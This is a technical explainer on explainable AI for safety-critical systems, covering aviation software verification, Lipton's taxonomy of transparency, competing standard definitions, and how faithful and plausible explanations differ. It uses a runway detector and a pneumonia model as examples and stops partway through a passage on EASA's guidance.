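# Explainable AI in safety-critical domains: transparency, interpretability, post-hoc explanation and what each can verify

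## What verification means for a learned model in a safety-critical system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that studies ways to help people understand how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Much of the demand for it comes from safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause other severe harm. Examples include the flight controls of an airliner and the software that steers an automated car. Before such a system enters service, its makers must show that it meets its stated requirements, which engineers call verification. They have established methods for verifying ordinary software, but these methods are poorly suited to systems that learn their behaviour from data. Researchers have proposed explanation as one remedy.

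A learned model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a camera image, into an output, such as the position of a runway in that image. Engineers choose the function's general form, then run a training procedure that adjusts its many numerical settings, called parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A neural network is a model that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, and it often has millions of parameters.

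### How engineers verify conventional aviation software

Aviation applies the older practice most strictly. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of airliners and other large airplanes, failures with worse effects must be rarer, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

| Severity of failure | Effect on people aboard | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
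|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Discomfort | about 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | 0 |

The software levels and objectives come from DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software that the American body RTCA completed in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA recognises the guidelines and describes them as containing objectives, activities that satisfy those objectives, and evidence that the objectives have been satisfied. Software whose failure would be more severe must meet more objectives, and more of them must be checked independently. At Level A, someone other than the author must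 do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with two objectives at Level D.

Most of the objectives serve to build a chain in which engineers write down what the system must do, refine this into software requirements, refine those into a design, and write code from the design. At each step, reviewers check that nothing has been lost or added. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reconstructs the logic of one such review: everything in the system requirements must reappear correctly in the software requirements, which must contain nothing that the system requirements do not call for. Engineers also trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves and each requirement forward to the tests that exercise it, and any code without a requirement or requirement without a test is a finding.

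According to the FAA, testing the finished product is enough on its own only for simple systems, which can be tested exhaustively. In a complex system, engineers may be unable to list every state the system can enter, or the tests would be too many to run. Statistical testing is also impractical for the most severe failures in the table. If a fault has a constant probability *p* of occurring in any hour, the probability of *n* hours without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). For a fault-free record to be meaningful evidence, that probability must be low, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes about 3/*p* hours. For *p* = 10⁻⁹, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

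So conventional assurance infers safety from the quality of the chain, with testing as one part of it. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, a set of slides on the previous edition of the guidelines, Rushby called the connection between the number of objectives met and the probability of failure a conundrum. In a later report, he relied on the historical record, writing that as of 2015 no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements for systems that software implemented. He also conceded that nobody really knows why the present practices work.

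A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. The main conclusion, such as "the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety", is supported by narrower conclusions, down to ones that a test result or a hazard log can settle directly. The argument also needs context, such as the software's operating environment, and assumptions, such as that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. Such an argument can strongly support its conclusion without proving it, so Rushby suggests that reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might be wrong.

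### What changes when behaviour comes from data

In conventional software, an identifiable stretch of code would carry out a requirement such as "mark the runway, not the taxiway beside it". A neural network has no such stretch. The code that runs it multiplies and adds, and an engineer can trace and test all of that code to the standard of Level A and still know next to nothing about whether the network can find a runway. The ability to tell runways from taxiways lies in the parameters, which the training procedure set and which no person wrote with a requirement in view. Rushby anticipated this problem in *Certification Opportunities for IMA*, where he considered it unproductive to treat a learning system as just another software implementation and then apply the guidelines to it.

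A learned model also lacks a detailed written requirement, because people train models largely for tasks that they cannot write down as rules. No document specifies what a pedestrian looks like in every light and posture, so developers use examples instead. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, describe the resulting life cycle as a loop. Developers train a model, measure it against criteria such as the share of pedestrians it finds and the number of life-size figures in bus advertisements it mistakes for pedestrians, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. Improving one result often worsens another, so the developer has to choose a balance. For a car, it may be right to accept many false alarms to miss fewer people. Developers also need to justify their choice of data, as they once justified a requirement. McDermid and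 colleagues give the example of showing that the training set covers every sort of road junction in the country where the car will drive.

It is therefore important to state where the system is supposed to work. A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, weather and hours of the day. Aviation has long had something similar, since the FAA expects applicants to show that equipment works across the whole operating envelope in the airplane's flight manual. For a learned model, though, the evidence that it works throughout its domain comes mostly from a test set, which is only a sample, made up of examples that the developers kept out of training.

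If a model makes no mistake on 10,000 test images, the formula above gives an error rate of at most about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That holds only if the images are independent draws from the conditions in which the model will work. Ten thousand consecutive video frames from a few sunny approaches do not meet that requirement. A tester also cannot safely assume that the model will treat similar inputs alike, as one often can within a single branch of ordinary code. McDermid and colleagues note that noise too faint for a person to see can change how an image model classifies an object. An average error rate also does not show how the model handles rare cases. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the conditions that developers must investigate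 separately, and adds that each retraining of a model reopens the question of certification.

In 2021 McDermid and colleagues found no widely agreed best way to verify and validate learned models, and thought assurance for them was unlikely ever to match the rigour of the standards for conventional software. Regulators have since been working on their own guidance. Aviation adopted its chain of requirements because testing alone was not enough. The basic difficulty is that a learned model removes much of that chain and leaves the testing.

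### Three questions about one runway detector

Asking whether an AI system "works" involves more than one question. Suppose a camera and a neural network outline the runway on a pilot's display during the approach. The network is required to outline the right strip in 99.9 per cent of images of paved runways taken by day in clear weather.

Verification means checking whether the model meets that requirement. The developers test it on 100,000 images, 500 from each of 200 airports, and count 100 errors, so the model passes.

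Validation means checking whether the requirement is right for the intended use. (This differs from a "validation set" in machine learning, which is data used to tune a model.) Here the requirement may well be wrong. All 100 errors could come from a single airport with a broad taxiway parallel to the runway. One image in five would then be wrong there, and an airplane landing at that airport would get bad guidance repeatedly on the same approach. The model would still meet its requirement, even if this led to an accident. A better test run would not help, because the fault lies in the choice of what to measure. In the incidents Rushby records, the software likewise did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. The FAA accordingly treats validation and verification as separate duties, so applicants must validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify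 that the design meets them.

Output checking means a person judging, during use, whether a particular output is right. The pilot looks up, sees the runway where the display has put it, and lands. This confirms the output for that approach, but it is little evidence about the next approach and even less about all 200 airports. Conversely, even if a model has been shown to be 99.9 per cent accurate, and everyone agrees that the requirement it was tested against is sound, it will still be wrong on about one image in a thousand, and the pilot cannot tell from that figure which image it is.

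A safety case can count on the pilot as a safeguard only if evidence supports that reliance. Where an applicant relies on crew action, the FAA wants verification that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. The warning is the difficult part for a runway detector, because a neat outline round the wrong strip looks exactly like one round the right strip.

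### Why people ask for explanations, and whether they need them

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability, the usual term for how far people can understand a model. The reasons varied and sometimes conflicted, but he found that people ask for interpretability when performance on a test set fails to capture what matters in deployment. The usual scores are calculated only from the model's predictions and the correct answers, so the demand for interpretability suggests that these scores are not enough. Lipton's example is hiring software, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although only productivity converts readily into a number to optimise. He argues that interpretation serves the aims that people care about but struggle to define formally.

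When no one can trace a learned model's behaviour to a requirement, a safety engineer may still be able to examine how the model reaches its outputs and judge whether the method is sound. McDermid and colleagues argue that autonomy moves decisions from people to machines, and that exposing how the machine decides is one way to gain confidence that the transfer has gone well. They see a use for explanation before deployment, in a safety case that defends the choice of model and data to a regulator, and another in operation, when a clinician has to decide whether to act on a prediction. The first use contributes to verification or validation and the second to output checking, so evidence that an explanation helps a clinician does not show that it supports the safety case. They also note that an explanation method can describe the weight a model gives to a feature but cannot justify it. The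 people who chose the data and trained the model have to provide that justification.

Alex John London in 2019, and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma in 2021, made a respectable case in medicine that a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, needs no explanation if thorough testing has shown it to be reliable. Lipton had already granted that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose".

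The reply depends on what "shown to be reliable" involves. Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so the two resemble each other. The test therefore measures how well the model performs if conditions stay as they were when the data was collected. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a random test split would have confirmed the pattern. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that kept them alive, and the prediction would have become false.

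Defenders of reliability can answer that this was poor testing, and that a proper trial takes place under the conditions of use. That is a good answer for many systems. If a scan reader works in one hospital, on one type of scanner, and an error rate of one in a hundred is tolerable, the hospital can learn most of what it needs to know from a few thousand well-chosen cases, and an explanation may add little. The answer weakens as the tolerable error rate approaches the lowest that any test can measure, and as conditions drift away from those sampled. An explanation could fill that gap only if it gave engineers true information about inputs that nobody has tested, and McDermid and colleagues warn that an explanation which looks more rigorous and complete than it is creates unjustified trust. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score had reason to object before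 any patient was at risk. A trial in which the model decided who got urgent care could have exposed the same error, but only through harm to the asthmatic patients in it.

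## How to tell transparency, interpretability and post-hoc explanation apart

A doctor could object to the pneumonia model because its own calculation showed asthma lowering the score. Suppose the hospital had instead used a neural network, with a second program that printed "risk lowered by asthma" beside each result. The screen would look the same, but the doctor would be reading the second program's description of the network's calculation, and that description may be wrong. Vendors, researchers and regulators apply the words "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" to both the calculation and the description, and sometimes to the model's paperwork.

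### Lipton's division

Lipton distinguished transparency from post-hoc interpretability. Transparency covers whatever helps a person understand how a model works. Post-hoc interpretability covers what else people can learn from a trained model, which need not reveal how it works. He divided transparency into three forms, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in all of it at once. In practice, someone with the inputs and the parameters should be able to work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. This is possible for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, if it has five inputs but not if it has five thousand. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people can only disagree about the limit by a few orders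 of magnitude.

A decision tree asks a yes-or-no question about the input, and each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. A tree twenty questions deep can have 2²⁰ outcomes, over a million, yet any one prediction takes only twenty answers. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed to make a single prediction. Someone checking one output of this tree only has to follow its twenty questions, but someone verifying the tree before use has to account for every possible outcome.

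He concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with two inputs, three internal units and one output has only thirteen parameters, and anyone with a calculator can work out its output in a few minutes. Knowing that a model is a decision tree is therefore not evidence that it is transparent unless we also know how large the tree is.

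*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that people can state. A decision-tree question such as "is the diastolic blood pressure over 150?" meets this standard. The thirteen-parameter network fails it if nobody can say what its second internal unit stands for. A model can therefore be simulatable without being decomposable. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs also fail.

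Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on the model's other inputs. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated before winter. Among the old, 10 per cent of the vaccinated and 20 per cent of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 2 per cent and 4 per cent. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people fall ill, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model without age as an input will give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, and adding age reverses the sign. Both weights correctly describe what their models compute, but the first is not evidence that the vaccine causes flu.

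*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Lipton notes that training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, even for unseen data. He found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods work well for reasons that people did not understand. A convergence guarantee has some value where engineers must retrain a model regularly, but it ensures only that training will find the best fit to the new data, and that fit may still be unsafe.

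The three forms of transparency can conflict. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency than deep networks, but they often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people recognise. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable, and asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to say which definition they mean.

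Post-hoc interpretability comes in several forms. A second model can write a sentence about the first model's decision. Researchers can alter an image until it strongly activates one unit inside a network, which gives a clue to what the unit detects. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour near one particular input, for instance by fitting a small linear model to the outputs around it. A program can also list the known cases that the network represents most similarly to the new one, much as a doctor cites earlier patients. Developers can use these methods without giving up accuracy, which is a large part of their appeal. Lipton adds that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, if at all, since nobody can trace the steps in a colleague's brain.

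Post-hoc explanations can misrepresent how a decision was made, whether they come from a person or a model. Lipton cites admissions officers who credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when, according to journalists and social scientists, these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He also describes a system in which one model played a game and another learned to explain its strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Because the second model learned from what players say, its explanations may not match what the first model did.

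Lipton did not consider his division absolute. Some techniques that engineers apply after training try to establish what individual parameters do, an aim he placed under transparency, and later research on the internals of large networks has made the boundary even less clear. The scheme is still in use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets and labelled each method with one of Lipton's three forms of transparency. They counted decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar stored cases, as algorithmically transparent. These labels suit a survey of methods, but a safety assessor has to examine a particular trained model, which may be a decision tree with a million outcomes and therefore too large to simulate.

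### The same words in other hands

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 400 works. They treat interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model makes sense to a person as it stands, and use "transparency" for much the same thing. They treat explainability as active, covering any step a model takes to clarify its workings. They also argue that explainability depends on the audience, since details that satisfy an engineer may be useless to a patient. Their final definition requires details or reasons that make a system's functioning "clear or easy to understand". This does not exclude a false account that the audience finds clear, although their glossary elsewhere describes an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision maker.

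The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read directly. She uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to explain a black box. So if a developer adds a heat map to a neural network, Lipton could say that the network has gained some post-hoc interpretability, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would say that it has become more explainable, and Rudin would say that it is still uninterpretable.

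ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, covers explainability and transparency in separate clauses (ISO/IEC, 2022). It defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that people can understand. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, adopted the same wording and noted that an explanation should answer "why" without claiming that the decision was the best one.

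Transparency in that standard means that appropriate information about the system is available to the people concerned. The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) changed "made available" to "communicated" and listed examples of such information, including performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. It explicitly excludes transparency from its concept of explainability. The ISO/IEC meaning of transparency is far from Lipton's, because a company can satisfy the ISO/IEC definition by sending the right facts to the right people even if nobody, including the company, understands how the model works.

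The published definition requires "appropriate" information, although the drafters had a stronger proposal available. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, had collected it at a workshop held to inform this specification and a related standard. Under that proposal, transparency would mean "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989. Almost all set requirements for transparency, but they differed considerably on what information to provide and to whom, and many of their definitions were also vague.

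In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) associates transparency with what happened in the system, explainability with how the system reached a decision, and interpretability with why it did so and what the result means to the user. A pilot who knows that a dashed outline on the display means low confidence therefore has some interpretability in NIST's sense, but may have no idea how the network finds a runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability differently for aviation.

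The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, knowledge of how the code carries it out, and knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and data. Discussions of machine learning rarely cover the last kind, but accident investigators depend on it, because a printed decision tree is of little use to them if the aircraft was running an older version.

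Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that a neural network can be explained however complex it is. An engineer can derive any output from the input, the parameters and the rules of arithmetic, and that derivation is an explanation in a sense that philosophers of science recognise, even though nobody can follow it. In their account, interpretation means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, and the new explanation may preserve the structure of the original or only approximate it.

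Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define explanation and interpretation by what people are trying to do. An "explanation attempt" aims to make a model's decisions understandable to end-users so that they will trust it, usually with a second, approximate model. An "interpretation attempt" aims to find out how the model really works, for developers and domain experts. The researchers offer these as working definitions for their argument and do not expect the field to agree on them. Their definition of a black box is useful beyond that argument because it makes opacity depend on the person. A model may be clear to its developer but opaque to the physician who uses it, or everyone may be able to follow its arithmetic while no scientist can explain why it should predict anything.

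| Source | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Umbrella for transparency and post-hoc interpretability | Information drawn from a trained model, not necessarily about its mechanism | Understanding of the model, its parts or its training |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Passive: how far a model makes sense as it stands | Active: steps that clarify the workings for a given audience | A model that people can understand by itself |
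| Rudin | A model that people can read in itself | A second model that accounts for a black box | – |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | – | Expressing the important factors behind results | Appropriate information available to those concerned |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | "Intrinsic": the structure holds the decision process in an intelligible form | Enabling a given audience to comprehend the reasons for behaviour | Appropriate information communicated to those concerned |
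| NIST | What an output means in view of the system's purpose | How the system reached a decision | What happened in the system |
| Creel | – | – | Knowledge of the algorithm, its code or a particular run |
| Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher | Turning an explanation into a more understandable one | An account in the sense used in philosophy of science | – |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Developers and domain experts can directly understand the decision process | A second, approximate model or a measure of which inputs matter | Internal logic that is fully visible and comprehensible |

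A dash marks a word that has no central role in that source.

Reading across these documents requires one fixed vocabulary, and Lipton's works well with a few additions. Interpretability remains the umbrella term, and it is always relative to a particular person. Transparency is understanding that comes from the model's own mechanism. An interpretable model is one built in a form people can read directly, such as a short rule list. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate procedure produces after training. Laws and standards often use "transparency" to mean the information a developer supplies about a system's data, performance and limits, but "disclosure" is a clearer word for this.

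### Why publishing a model does not make it understood

The phrase "black box" causes the same confusion because it has two meanings, which ISO/IEC TS 6254 separates. With a *closed* box, outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque* box lacks intrinsic interpretability, so people cannot follow its decision process even if they can inspect the box.

The two conditions vary independently. A bank may run a three-question decision tree on its own servers and show customers only the result, although anyone could follow the tree if the bank published it. The reverse is true of a neural network with open weights. Its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, but the network is still opaque. A language model of modest size has about seven billion parameters. Reading one per second, day and night, would take more than 220 years, and the reader would still not know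 what any of them was for. According to a note to the ISO/IEC definition, access alone is not enough, and a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) gives an extreme example. Any program on an ordinary computer could "explain" itself by printing the contents of its memory after every instruction. The printout would be completely accurate but useless for all but trivial problems.

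Open weights are still valuable to an assessor because they let people outside the company run the model on their own test data, confirm that the version in service is the one the developer tested, and try explanation methods that need access to the internals. An assessor has to do this further work to understand the model. Genovesi and colleagues therefore checked separately whether each document linked transparency to publishing a model's trained parameters and whether it linked transparency to explaining a particular output. A supplier could do either without the other, so a contract that demands "transparency" should specify which is required.

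### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Explanations often have both properties, but a safety assessor needs to know what happens when an explanation has one without the other.

Suppose the runway detector from the earlier example finds runways by their approach lights. A heat map that highlights the painted numbers at the end of the runway would be plausible, because pilots use those numbers, but unfaithful. Now suppose the detector relies instead on the colour of the grass, and another explanation method correctly reports this. The explanation is faithful but sounds absurd, so an engineer in a hurry may blame the method. Yet it is more valuable than the heat map, because it shows that the detector may fail when the grass turns brown.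 In the pneumonia case, too, the useful fact about the model was one that no doctor would have found medically plausible.

Plausible explanations are easy to find because many explanations fit the same behaviour. Sheh and Monteath compare explaining decisions to drawing curves through points on a graph. Infinitely many explanations match a single decision, just as infinitely many functions pass through a single point. More decisions rule some explanations out, but any finite number may leave infinitely many, of which only one corresponds to the process inside the system. They call the others "post-hoc rationalisations" and warn that users may be unable to distinguish them from the correct one.

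ISO/IEC TS 6254 makes a related distinction. It defines a *rationale* as an explanation that identifies causes that affected the decision, and a *justification* as one that gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, without assuming anything about what affected it. Because both count as explanations, a supplier can truthfully report that its product explains its decisions "in accordance with TS 6254" while offering reasons that played no part in them. The specification also allows an explanation for end-users to favour comprehension over faithfulness, for example by picking out the inputs that a loan applicant could change. That may well serve the applicant better, but the same explanation would misinform a certification engineer.

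Another measure in the specification, *behavioural accuracy*, is how closely the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. It is easier to measure than faithfulness, since an assessor only needs to compare two sets of outputs, but it is weaker evidence. A detector that uses the lights and an explanation that refers to the painted numbers will agree on every test image in which both are clearly visible, but will disagree on an approach with the lights switched off. Sheh and Monteath say that, in general, the only way to find out where a post-hoc rationalisation departs from the system, and by how much, is to probe it with more inputs.

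Afroogh and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, which Rudin had also made. If a second model, built to explain the first, were completely faithful to it, people could read the second model instead. The first would then be interpretable and need no separate explanation. So any explanation that remains distinct from its model must be unfaithful, or at best of unknown faithfulness.

The argument is strong against a short account that claims to describe the whole of a large network, because if such an account were exact, the developer could install it and discard the network. It is weaker against a narrow claim, such as "On this image, changing the colour of the grass does not move the outline", which can be exactly true while leaving almost all of the network undescribed. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from completeness, which is how much detail an explanation gives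 about what the model is doing. An explanation would have to be perfect in both respects to equal the model. Safety arguments often need only a narrow claim, but it is hard to state one precisely enough to test and then to stop readers from taking it for a general one.

### Four questions that sort an explanation

An assessor who receives something labelled "explanation" can place it by asking:

1. Is the account the model itself, or did a person or program make it from the model?
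2. Does it cover the whole model or one output?
3. Who can follow it?
4. What would show it to be false?

The table gives answers to the first three questions for six common items. A forest here means a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. An attribution chart is a bar chart that shows each input's share in an output. A heat map uses colours to show the same for each region of an image. A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model to describe its intended use, test results and limits.

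| Item | The model, or made from it? | Whole model or one output? | Who can follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-node decision tree | The model | Whole model | Anyone who knows what the inputs mean |
| Forest of 1,000 trees | The model | Whole model | Nobody in full; a specialist can follow any one tree |
| Attribution chart | Made by a separate procedure | Usually one output | Someone who knows how the procedure assigns the numbers |
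| Heat map on an X-ray | Made by a separate procedure | One output | A radiologist can recognise the place, but not what the model detected there |
| Model card | Written by people about the model | Whole model, but not its mechanism | The buyers, engineers or regulators it addresses |
| Chatbot's stated reasons | A further output of the model | One output | Anyone who reads the language |

The remaining question, what would show the account false, needs more room because each item can be wrong in its own way.

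A five-node decision tree might send pneumonia patients to urgent care if their blood oxygen is below 90 per cent or they are over 80, and send everyone else home. The tree is itself the model, so there is no separate explanation to check for faithfulness. Its rules may still be medically wrong, but a doctor can identify patients it would wrongly send home, such as a 60-year-old man with normal oxygen and failing kidneys, by reading the rules alone.

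A forest is equally open to inspection but much harder to understand. If it has 1,000 trees and each checks fifteen conditions, one prediction takes 15,000 checks. Each condition has a plain meaning, so the forest is largely decomposable in Lipton's sense, but with so many checks it is hardly simulatable. A single counterexample would refute a claim about the forest such as "it never sends home a patient with low oxygen". Software can search for a counterexample, but a person reading through the trees is unlikely to find one.

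An attribution chart can be wrong about the model even when the software that drew it worked correctly. If blood pressure has the tallest bar, an engineer can change the blood pressure and see whether the output moves as the chart suggests. An accurate chart can still leave out what matters. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations that identify which inputs a system used from explanations that show how it used them, and most attribution charts only identify the inputs. A tall bar for age, for example, does not show whether the model treats ages 79 and 81 differently.

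The heat map is the same kind of explanation as the attribution chart, though it looks more like something a radiologist would draw. An engineer can test it by altering the highlighted region and watching the output. A radiologist who agrees that the map highlights the diseased part of the lung is judging whether it is plausible, and would agree even if the model had responded to a text marker elsewhere on the film. Lipton notes that a common form of heat map is valid only for the exact image it was computed from, and that moving one pixel may produce a very different map. A good map for one patient's X-ray is therefore no evidence about the next patient's.

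A model card, like any report, can misstate the model's accuracy or leave out a hospital where it performed badly. An auditor can check the card by repeating the tests or inspecting the records. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) sets out a vocabulary for such disclosures, with entries for intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses, and verification and validation. All of these entries could be accurate and still not explain how the model reaches any of its decisions. The card is evidence about the testing, so an assessor should file it with the test reports.

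A chatbot's stated reasons are the easiest explanation to mistake for the mechanism, because they are written in fluent, first-person prose. The same network produces the reasons and the answer, but the reasons may not describe how it produced the answer. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, they are additional output that accompanies a decision. Suppose a chatbot recommends a low dose "because of the patient's kidney disease". An engineer can delete the kidney disease from the question and ask again. If the dose stays the same, the disease was not necessary for the answer. This test alone can't rule out that the disease played a part, because the patient's age could have been enough to produce the low dose without it.

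### What each kind requires from a verifier

If an account of a model is the model itself, reviewers can check the model directly by reading it. They can compare the five-node tree with the requirements line by line, much as they would review conventional code. Whatever they find in the tree is true of the system, provided that the tree in service is the one they read, so knowledge of a particular run, in Creel's sense, matters here. The engineers also have to show that the tree receives the right inputs in the right units.

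When an explanation is separate from the model it explains, a developer who proves something about the explanation must also show that it holds for the model. Suppose a developer offers a readable decision tree as an explanation of the runway detector and proves that the tree meets the requirement of 99.9 per cent accuracy. If the tree and the network agree on 99 per cent of images, the network could be wrong on as many as 1 per cent, ten times the permitted rate, even if the tree were perfect. The developer would need evidence of much closer agreement before applying the proof to the network, and that evidence would come from the same kind of sampling that the explanation was supposed to supplement. Lipton similarly writes that researchers can show transparency directly, but those who offer post-hoc interpretability should fix a clear objective and demonstrate that their method achieves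 it.

Checking a model's output sometimes doesn't require a faithful explanation. A diagnosis program might highlight a small fracture on an X-ray, and the radiologist might then see the fracture and confirm the diagnosis. Whether the network responded to the fracture or to something else doesn't matter for this patient, because the radiologist has checked the evidence independently. Lipton accepts this use when he says that a diagnosis model can inform a doctor by pointing to similar cases, without showing how the model works. In ISO/IEC's terms, a true justification is enough here, even if it is not the model's rationale. In a safety case, the same highlight would not count as evidence that the network detects fractures unless the developer had first shown that the highlighting was faithful. Nor would it help the radiologist if she could see nothing there to confirm, because she would have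 to decide how far to trust the highlight without being able to check it.

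## How to specify what an explanation must establish, and for whom

A radiologist who can see the fracture for herself can use a highlight that would be worthless in a safety case. How accurate and detailed an explanation has to be depends on its use, so a developer should write that use down before choosing a method. The record needs four entries:

1. The user, including what that person already knows.
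2. The moment of use, including how long the user has.
3. The claim that the explanation is to support, worded so that it could turn out to be false.
4. The other evidence for that claim.

The claim usually takes the most work to write. "This heat map shows how the detector recognises runways" is too vague for any test to refute. "In clear daylight, the colour of the grass does not change which strip the detector outlines" is better, because a single pair of images could refute it. The fourth entry stops a developer from counting the same evidence twice. For example, heat maps computed from test images of 200 airports, like the test itself, provide no evidence about any other airport.

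### Four users of one runway detector

The runway detector from the earlier example met its requirement of 99.9 per cent accuracy, but all 100 of its errors came from one airport with a broad taxiway beside the runway. Four people might want that explained, and each needs a different explanation.

| User | Moment of use | Claim to support | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | During development, with weeks to spare | The width of the taxiway causes the errors | Edited images with a narrower taxiway; results after retraining |
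| Certifier | Before approval, with months to spare | Within the stated conditions, grass colour does not change which strip the detector outlines | Test results by airport and season; records of how the developers chose the data |
| Pilot | On the approach, with seconds to spare | This outline is fit to use now | The view ahead; navigation instruments |
| Accident investigator | After the event, with months to spare | On this approach, the taxiway's width led the detector to outline the wrong strip | Recorded images, outputs and alerts; the crew's actions |

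The developer can work with an unreliable explanation because she can test it, and a wrong lead wastes only an afternoon. If an attribution method points to the taxiway's width, for example, she can narrow the taxiway in the images and see whether the outline moves back to the runway.

The certifier has to accept or reject a general claim about images that nobody has taken yet, so an explanation that only suggests what to investigate is not enough. He needs to know how often the explanation method is wrong and the range of conditions over which the claim holds. For example, the claim may cover grass that varies from green to brown but not snow.

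On a normal approach at about 140 knots, a pilot 200 feet above the ground has about 16 seconds until touchdown, which is too little time to interpret a heat map. A heat map drawn over the taxiway might also look as convincing as one drawn over the runway. A more useful display would remove the outline when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence for such a display would be a measured error rate, and the pilot would not need to know how the network works.

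The investigator has time but only one event to study. If she has the recorded camera images and the exact version of the network, she can rerun the network on the approach, changing one feature at a time to see what moves the outline. A heat map saved during the flight would be a poor substitute, because it would preserve only what the explanation program computed.

### How EASA separates engineers' needs from pilots'

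EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, is the most detailed aviation guidance on these questions. It covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. The paper is not binding, but it describes what EASA is likely to expect from applicants. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results.

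EASA divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want to see in detail how the system works internally. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

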